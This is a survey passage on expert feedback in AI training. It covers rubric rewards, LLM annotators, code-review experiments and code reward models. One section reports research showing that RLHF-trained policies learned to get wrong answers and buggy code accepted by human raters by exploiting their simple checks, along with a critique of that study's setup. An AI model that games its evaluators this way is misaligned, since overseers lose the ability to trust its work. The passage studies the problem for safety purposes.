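Most of the variation in marks (81.8%) was specific to the case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%, so harsh or lenient graders were not the main cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed much more often when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded (28.0%) than when it was clear (13.2%). When the medicine was uncertain but the conversation was not missing anything, the rate was only 13.4%. Fuller prompts might therefore reduce disagreement a little, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

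No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate stable differences of opinion from inconsistency within individual physicians. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Adding raters would average out such inconsistency, but if physicians hold different, stable views, it would only show which view is more common.

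In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists differed consistently when they rated 360 model-written replies about mental health, even though they used the same instructions. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, probably because they differed over how much risk to accept and how directive a reply should be. Each had a coherent clinical approach, so a reward model trained on their average rating might reward a style of reply that none of them would choose.

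### Turning expert judgment into a checklist

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. An expert can write it once, and a language model can then check any number of answers against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues turn the results into a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric with one criterion, such as a correct final number, is the same as a verifiable reward.

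One of their training questions describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq to avoid correcting the acidity too fast. The table applies the weights used in training to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, without showing a calculation.

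| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the working (40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains what the base deficit means | 0.3 | No | No |
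| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Score (points out of 5.3) | | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Answer A would give the patient five times the recommended dose, yet it scores almost as well as answer B because a weighted sum lets correct arithmetic offset a dangerous recommendation. The score also depends on how strictly the model applies each criterion. The full wording of the criterion about showing working also mentions the reduced dose, so a strict grader would mark it as unmet and lower A's score to 0.32.

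Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grading model the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. In principle, a dangerous dose in an answer could then determine the whole mark. This method produced the best results overall.

### What rubrics add in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in separate runs on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models, rather than experts, wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers. Compared with rewards from a model that marked each answer out of 10, rubric-based rewards improved scores in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The science result is useful because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and the researchers used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, as grader in training and testing.

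A smaller experiment compared physicians' rubrics with model-written ones. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Mark out of 10, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
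| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics that a model wrote when given a clinician-approved answer. Without that answer, the model's rubrics did about 4 points worse. The clinicians' knowledge seems to have mattered more than who turned it into criteria. The weights seem to have mattered little, since removing the importance labels from the rubrics in another test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

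In ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues measured what physicians add by revising rubrics. GPT-5.1 used the physicians' majority preference to draft a rubric for each of the 7,034 questions, and physicians then corrected the drafts. The researchers also worked with physicians to condense recurring criteria into 119 general principles, from which a model could write rubrics for new questions. They trained Qwen3-4B with each type of rubric.

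| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Physicians' revisions | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| From the 119 principles | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 51.0 |
| From the principles, 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 61.3 |

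Physicians' revisions added about 4 points on HealthBench and 7 on medical reasoning. The paper says the revisions made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower than with the unrevised drafts. Adding more questions with principle-based rubrics then gave better results than the physicians' revisions on every test here except medical reasoning.

The physicians worked quickly, spending 632 hours in total, or about five and a half minutes per question, according to the paper. Each rubric needed at least one review and one independent audit, and about a quarter went through more than one round. If the total includes time spent on the original preference labels, each step took a minute or less on average. More careful revision might have helped more.

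The largest gain in the table is in creative writing, although all the training questions were medical. The policy may have learned to follow instructions better, or it may have learned to write in a way that AI judges rate highly, since an AI judge scored that test. Either way, much of what it learned was not specific to medicine.

Rubrics can also reward covering many points over making the right one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these answers met only 34% of the criteria. Eleven leading models met between 40% and 52%, but GPT-5.1 graded their answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Doctors probably leave out much that a rubric lists because the person asking doesn't need it, but a policy trained on such a rubric would be rewarded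 for including it.

HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench with 525 questions from clinicians, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed*. For their main measure, Zheng and colleagues instead give an answer no credit until it meets 10 of the 30 criteria, the average for physicians. The measure still counts every criterion equally, so an answer can pass the threshold while missing the most urgent one.

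Developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes training that used verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open questions. The combination did better than either method alone. Other researchers have used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics.

### Language models in place of expert annotators

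Rubrics still need experts to write or check them. Having a language model do the experts' labelling is cheaper, but the results in 2024 were discouraging. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, gave models the same written guidelines that experts had followed on six datasets from finance, law and biomedicine. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels 67.8% of the time.

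Their follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), used 200 items from each of five datasets. The four ordinary models averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy, and all four averaged lower when asked to reason step by step. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did only slightly better. The best ordinary model reached 86.5% at finding types of clause in contracts, but only 47% at identifying which of seven functions a passage serves in a court decision.

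These results are too old to show what current models can do. They also score models against labels that experts had agreed on, which count as 100% correct. A single expert would also score below 100%, so the gap between a model and an ordinary expert annotator was smaller than the gap between the model's score and 100%.

Studies that also measure how closely experts agree with one another give models a fairer comparison. Borgohain and Mariathas compared GPT-4.1's marks on HealthBench criteria with physicians' marks and reported a score of 0.709, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 cases and reported 0.707. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a similar pattern across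 studies. Models agreed with physicians most closely on structured tasks such as checking documentation. On complex reasoning, they agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with one another.

That standard is easy to meet when experts barely agree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. If the pairs were equally difficult, a judge could match individual experts at most about 70% of the time, by always choosing the majority's favourite. GPT-5.5 was close to that limit, but with so few pairs its true rate could be from 54% to 80%. The limit also doesn't measure whether the majority was right.

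The legal evidence is similar. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 machine-written appeal judgments. A model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.45 to 0.77 on four qualities, including legal reasoning. Kappa was 0.45 for whether the judgment correctly predicted the outcome of the appeal. The paper calls this substantial, but it would count as moderate on most scales.

Average agreement can also hide a consistent difference between the criteria that experts and models apply. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of a simulated counselling session. They often criticised the AI counsellor for being too directive and responding only superficially to emotion. The AI evaluators often gave credit for a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning, even when the emotional response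 was shallow. Claude Opus 4.8's evaluations came closest to the experts' concerns. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.03 to 0.26, so comparing scores alone could easily have missed the difference found in the experts' comments.

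## Experiments on whether trained raters catch errors

Raters can all agree and still be wrong. To measure how often they miss mistakes, researchers need answers whose correctness they already know, either from thorough tests or because someone planted the errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such answers to measure how well people judged a model's work before and after RLHF.

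### Approval without correctness

The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The reading questions came from the QuALITY dataset. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had two answer choices, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer.

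Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, to judge the programs. The researchers tested each person on ten programs, dismissed those who cheated or were careless, and kept 10. These raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. For the reading questions, the researchers kept 35 of 45 native English speakers, including teachers, writers and editors, and gave them three minutes per question. The raters judged answers to 250 questions from each dataset without knowing which version of the model had written them.

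Each policy had 7 billion parameters. One reading policy was trained with a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena. The programming policy was rewarded when its code passed two simple tests.

| Before → after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general chat reward | Programming |
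|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, so the extra approval was mostly mistaken. Readers did worse than chance at judging answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward. The last row compares answers from before and after RLHF only on questions that the model got wrong both times.

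Nine of the ten programming raters made more errors when judging programs the model wrote after RLHF. With so few raters, the average increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, because the raters spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters who could not follow the logic relied on testing. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

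The payments may have encouraged guessing. A programming rater earned $9 for a correct judgment at full confidence, $1 for an incorrect one and $2 for answering "unsure", so a random guess at full confidence paid $5 on average. The same payments applied before and after RLHF, so they can't explain the rise in errors by themselves, but they make the raters' stated confidence hard to interpret.

### A stand-in for the programming raters

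Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, they noticed that raters relied heavily on simple tests and wrote an average of 2.4 per program. They therefore gave the policy a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that programs from the original model passed most often.

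This stand-in reward predicted a rater's judgments nearly as well as another rater's judgments did, and better than true correctness did. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between true correctness and human judgments.

But the stand-in was also a weak verifiable reward. A policy trained to pass simple tests will tend to get past raters who write simple tests. An ordinary reward model reads code without running it, so it would miss different errors. The experiment is good evidence that optimising against the raters' favourite check makes that check less useful, but weaker evidence about how far a reward model trained on the same raters' labels would lead a policy to mislead them.

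In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, which for programs meant passing every test. Raters judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than in the main runs. The programming raters' confidence also became a better predictor of whether they were right. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. However, approval rose only slightly or fell in the control run, so the raters also largely missed a real improvement.

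### Faults in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found in the code when they set out to build on these results. During training, the software cut each reading passage to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from what was left. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward a plausible argument but not check it, and a policy trained under these conditions has little to learn except how to make its answers sound right.

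Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general chat reward. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy did not learn to answer correctly, but it probably does not explain the whole original result.

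Wen and colleagues said the limited information was part of the design, since real raters don't have time to check long documents either. But the 2024 paper does not mention this and presents the setup as standard practice.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and lost their endings. Programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment or collect any new human ratings.

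These objections apply less to the raters' performance before RLHF. The raters accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs in the comparison, and their error rate on reading questions was above 40%, where guessing would give 50%. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so nobody could have read it properly in three minutes.

### Longer reviews and model-written critiques

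OpenAI's contractors had more experience and far more time. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues drew reviewers from the same pool that rated answers for ChatGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

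To create test cases with known bugs, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the code without knowing what was wrong. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find than natural ones, so the test was harder than typical code review.

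McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to write critiques that quote a passage of code and explain what is wrong with it. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. It checked only that the path began with `/safedir`, so a file in `/safedir2` would also pass. CriticGPT caught this error, but it also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, which the request allowed.

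CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poorer results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and lastly to the difficulty of some bugs. A general programming background was evidently not always enough to review the code.

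For assisted reviews, the contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. On natural bugs, their reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those of unassisted contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Contractors comparing reviews without knowing who wrote them preferred assisted reviews to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques 62.8% of the time, but the difference between the two rates is not meaningful given the margins of error.

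What people added was mostly a filter for false alarms. Critiques by people alone contained the fewest invented bugs and trivial complaints, CriticGPT's contained many more, and the assisted reviews fell in between. Part of this trade-off is a matter of length, because a critique that makes more claims is likelier to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled it by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

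$$r(c) + \lambda\, n(c)$$

where $r(c)$ is a reward model's score for critique $c$ and $n(c)$ is the number of code passages it comments on. With a larger $\lambda$, the search accepts a lower score in exchange for more comments. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training labels, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of labels and training a policy for each one. They also did not test whether assisted labels lead to better policies at all.

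CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who read its critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating 6% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it had flagged half of the answers, for example, 24% of those would be 12% of the total.

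Critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two programs, one of which passed all the tests, and could not run either. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The critic, an early version, often missed the bugs too, so its critiques could not help contractors find them.

### Tests with professional developers

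Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a similar test with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers put 48 issues into 12 small programs. Most concerned structure, documentation or performance, but some were bugs, such as a hexadecimal converter that used base 8.

| Starting point | Median share of planted issues found | Issues reported per review |
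|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 7.7 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 |
| A review listing every planted issue | 100% | 9.6 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so developers who started from a ChatGPT review found few others. They kept 89% of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had marked. Across all the reviews, unassisted developers commented on 484 different lines, while those with ChatGPT's help commented on 371. The additional issues that the assisted developers reported were mostly minor, and they were no faster or more confident than the unassisted developers.

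The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. Developers readily accepted correct comments (third row of the table), so the quality of the AI review largely determined the quality of their own reviews.

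More recent studies with developers have mostly measured preferences. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to start from an AI review, although they worried about false alarms. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four security holes. Besides correctness, participants favoured clear explanations and fixes that looked easy to install. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two fixes. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix. The study does not measure how often people chose a faulty fix, but it shows that an irrelevant label can change which fix someone prefers.

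### Specialists checking facts

Outside programming, even people judging claims in their own research field miss many errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each had published on the subject and chosen the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers, and the specialists knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

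The specialists got only 60.8% of the test items right. Four in five items were false or unsupported, so if any rejection counted as correct, someone who rejected everything would have scored 80%. The specialists must therefore have accepted many false or unsupported claims.

Huang and colleagues then had AI systems check the same claims and present evidence wherever they disagreed with the current label. The specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the test items reached 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the claims again or from following a more accurate system. Still, judging a specific objection seems much easier than searching a whole literature for one.

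In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had non-specialist raters check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of raters 80.6% and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, the majority vote was more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

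Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when raters also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found. When they also saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied too much on the AI. Once raters had improved with practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people judge a model's answers to questions outside their expertise. The participants knew the model was usually right. Doing research online made them more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong. In a separate study, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall.

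### False alarms from newer reviewers

AI code reviewers have improved much since CriticGPT. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. They rejected 10.6% of programs labeled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Many of these rejected programs turned out to have real defects. On a more strictly checked set, the rejection rates were 3.7% and 5.9%.

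False alarms become a bigger problem as policies improve. If 95 of 100 programs are correct and a reviewer wrongly rejects 10.6% of the correct ones, it will raise about ten false alarms. Even if it also flags all five incorrect programs, a rater who trusts every alarm will be wrong about two times in three. If it wrongly rejected only 3.7%, there would be three or four false alarms.

A critique can also contain more information than its verdict. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), one setting of Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 faulty patches, but in 16 of those cases its review had named the defect. A rater who read the whole review, not just the verdict, could have caught those mistakes.

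OpenAI later built a reviewer into its coding models and found that it caught more bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run the code. The reviewer now checks every code change at the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive but warns that developers may rely on it too heavily.

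### Which raters, how long and with what tools

RLHF depends on raters being able to tell which answer is better. Together, these studies suggest when raters can realistically be expected to do this for technical work, although none of them varied expertise, time and tools one at a time.

Three minutes is clearly too short to check a long document, and ten is too short for a hard algorithm. Raters need more time, but it isn't always enough to catch every bug. OpenAI's contractors took 50 minutes and still missed bugs that a model found. Years of experience didn't guarantee success either. Knowing the particular library or research field probably helps more than seniority, although the DeepFact specialists had such knowledge and still did badly without help.

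Running the code helps raters catch errors only if the test inputs are demanding enough. Wen's raters could run every program, but they chose easy inputs, and the policy had trained on easy tests. Tests written by someone else that covered unusual cases would have exposed many of the errors they missed. Where such tests exist, it makes more sense to use them to check correctness and to ask people about readability, design and whether the program does what the user wanted.

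The most promising way to catch errors that no test covers is to have a rater who knows the subject and has enough time check a strong AI reviewer's specific objections against the code or the source. Tufano and colleagues suggest that raters finish their own review before seeing the AI's, so that the AI's review doesn't limit what they look for. Developers can measure how well any such setup works by planting known errors among the items that raters judge, as Huang and colleagues did. Agreement between specialists is a poor substitute, because specialists who rely on the same shortcuts will miss the same bugs.

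## Reward models for code and mathematics tested outside their subject

A developer can use a reward model to score a program even when the program has no tests and human raters miss its bugs. But most reward models were trained mainly on chat, and the code benchmarks described so far mostly check whether a program is correct. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested about 45 existing reward models on a wider range of qualities. Other researchers have tested transfer in different directions, such as from code to chat and from mathematics to code.

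### How general reward models judge code

The Themis benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. One program in each pair is better on one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Some pairs, such as contest submissions before and after a bug fix, come from earlier datasets. The rest come from changes to real projects on GitHub.

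| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (general) | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Nemotron-70B-Reward (general) | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| WorldPM-72B (forum votes, then general) | 86.0 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (general) | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| AceMath-72B-RM (mathematics) | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
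| AceCodeRM-7B (code correctness) | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B (code, all five criteria) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

The figures are pairwise accuracies in percent. The general reward models got 86–89% of the correctness pairs right but only 61–67% of the speed pairs. Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for anything except correctness. That is fair for the specialist mathematics and code models, which often scored close to chance, but too harsh on the best general models, which got about three in four readability and security pairs right. Just over half of the pairs concern correctness, so an overall average hides most of the weakness on the other criteria.

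Even when judging correctness, most reward models did much worse on bug fixes from GitHub than on contest problems. They also had trouble distinguishing a program that passes most of its tests from one that passes them all, though only 37 pairs test this.

Several reward models that write their scores as text ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Ties, such as when a model gives both programs 4 out of 5, probably count as errors.

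Three related models in the results give a rough idea of what extra training in one subject does. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a general model, got 79.3% of correctness pairs right. A version that, judging by its name, had further training on 100,000 code examples got 79.8%, and a similar version for mathematics got 77.8%. Both did slightly worse than the original on each of the other four criteria.

### Preferences mined from merged commits

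A commit is a saved change to a project's files. In an established project, a programmer usually proposes changes in a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge them. If the maintainer merges a commit that replaces a slow search with a faster one, the old and new versions form a preference pair for speed.

This feedback is implicit, but it is closer to expert feedback than a forum vote is, because the programmer and the maintainer know the project, can often run its tests, and will have to work with the result.

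Paul and colleagues collected these pairs in five steps:

1. They searched public GitHub archives for commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. Language models suggested search terms for each criterion. The commits found with those terms served as training data for small classifiers, which then found more commits of the same kind.
3. The researchers kept commits from merged pull requests that nobody had later reverted. The projects needed at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.
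4. Several language models had to agree that the commit had one clear purpose.
5. A language model wrote a request that the code could answer, because a reward model needs a prompt as well as an answer.

A merge shows that someone found the whole change acceptable, but not that the new version is better. The fourth step helps by removing commits with several purposes, but it relies on language models to infer those purposes. A programmer may also intend to speed up a function and fail. Some of the contest pairs in the benchmark have measured running times, whereas the commits have only an inferred purpose.

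Maintainers also miss bugs, as the code review experiments showed. Leaving out reverted commits removes some bad changes, but a project may fix a mistake in a later commit instead of reverting it, and the faulty version then still counts as the better one. For readability, the new version may only be closer to that project's conventions.

A reward model could also learn shortcuts from commits. Security fixes often add a missing check, so a model might learn to give higher scores to longer code with more checks, whether or not the checks do anything. The request can also leak information if a language model writes it after seeing the change, because it may describe the new version more closely than the old one.

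These weaknesses affect the comparison between Themis-RM and the other models. Commits supply about nine in ten of the benchmark's readability and memory pairs and nearly four in five of its security pairs. Themis-RM was trained on commits from the same pipeline, although from earlier dates and different projects. Two of the contest datasets also supplied both training and test data. Its large lead shows that preferences in commits are consistent enough to carry over from one project to another. It is less certain how much better than the other models it would judge code from other sources.

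### Training on one criterion or all five

Themis-RM's training had two stages, like the preference-model pre-training that Askell and colleagues tried in 2021. In the first, the model learned from about 110,000 general preference pairs, covering qualities such as relevance and helpfulness. In the second, it learned from more than 350,000 code pairs, which came from commits, programming contests and programs into which the researchers had inserted bugs. Both stages used the same loss:

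$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;-\;\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid p,x)\;+\;\mu\,(r_w+r_l)^2$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the better and worse programs, and $p$ is an optional instruction that names the criterion. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second trains the model to keep predicting the text of the better program, and the third keeps scores from drifting far from zero. (The paper prints the third term with the opposite sign, which would encourage extreme scores, but describes it as a penalty.)

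The instruction lets the model score the same program differently for different purposes, so a fast but unreadable function can score well on speed and poorly on readability. Of the training examples, 65% named one criterion, 20% listed all five and 15% had no instruction.

| Version of Themis-RM-8B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 89.8 |
| All five criteria listed when scoring | 88.2 |
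| No instructions about criteria | 87.9 |
| No extra loss terms | 87.2 |
| No extra loss terms and no general stage | 85.1 |
| Five single-criterion models merged into one | 77.1 |

The general stage added about 2 points, as did naming the criterion. Merging the weights of separately trained models worked badly, probably because their scores were on different scales, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent.

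Paul and colleagues also trained a model on each criterion alone and tested it on all five:

| Trained on | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
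| All five | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |

Training on all five criteria gave the best result on each one. The gain was largest for readability, at 15 points. Some of the improvement may come from transfer between criteria, but the combined model was also trained on many more pairs, including many more commits of every kind.

The paper concludes that training on correctness transfers better to the other criteria than training on those criteria transfers to correctness, but its figures do not clearly support this. The model trained on correctness scored 59–76% on the other criteria, while models trained on the other criteria scored 70–79% on correctness.

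Skywork's general reward model beat the model trained only on correctness at judging speed, memory and readability. On readability, it also beat the model trained on readability commits (75.1% against 71.1%). Some of Skywork's training pairs may have involved code, but its broad preference data was still more useful for judging readability than data on which programs are correct.

### Languages missing from the training pairs

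Paul and colleagues tested transfer between programming languages by training 8B models on 50,000 pairs each. A model trained only on Python pairs scored 86.0% on Python and almost as well on JavaScript and Ruby, but 70–74% on C, C#, C++, Go and Java. A model trained only on Java pairs scored 87.9% on Java and 75–82% on the other languages. A model trained on pairs from all eight languages scored 83–88% on each.

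The paper suggests that judgment carries over best between languages that handle types the same way. Python, JavaScript and Ruby check types while a program runs, whereas the other five check most types before it runs. The mix of criteria in the benchmark also differs between languages, which could explain part of the pattern.

The Python-only model's scores differed by up to 16 points between languages, which is a substantial gap, although Paul and colleagues describe the differences as small for all of these models. Skywork's general model scored between 77% and 85% in every language and beat the Python-only model in all five languages where the latter did poorly. The Python-only model's underlying language model had almost certainly been trained on plenty of code in those languages, but that didn't make up for having preference pairs only in Python.

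### From code to chat and mathematics

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) further trained a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on code alone and found that it also improved on chat and mathematics compared with the original. Most of CodeScaler's ability to judge chat came from Skywork, so only the change from Skywork's score can count as transfer.

The training pairs came from a policy being trained on about 24,000 programming problems with unit tests as the reward. The policy generated eight programs per problem. A program that passed every test counted as better than one that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. The researchers added examples in which the worse answer solved a different problem, so that the reward model would learn to check the code against the request.

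| Part of RM-Bench | Skywork 8B | CodeScaler 8B | Change at 4B | Change at 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 73.6 | 76.9 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 79.9 | +5.4 | +3.3 |
| Chat | 80.6 | 83.0 | +2.2 | +4.8 |
| Safety | 96.5 | 96.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hard pairs | 67.0 | 71.8 | +4.8 | +7.0 |
| Normal pairs | 85.5 | 87.9 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Easy pairs | 91.8 | 92.5 | +0.8 | −1.1 |

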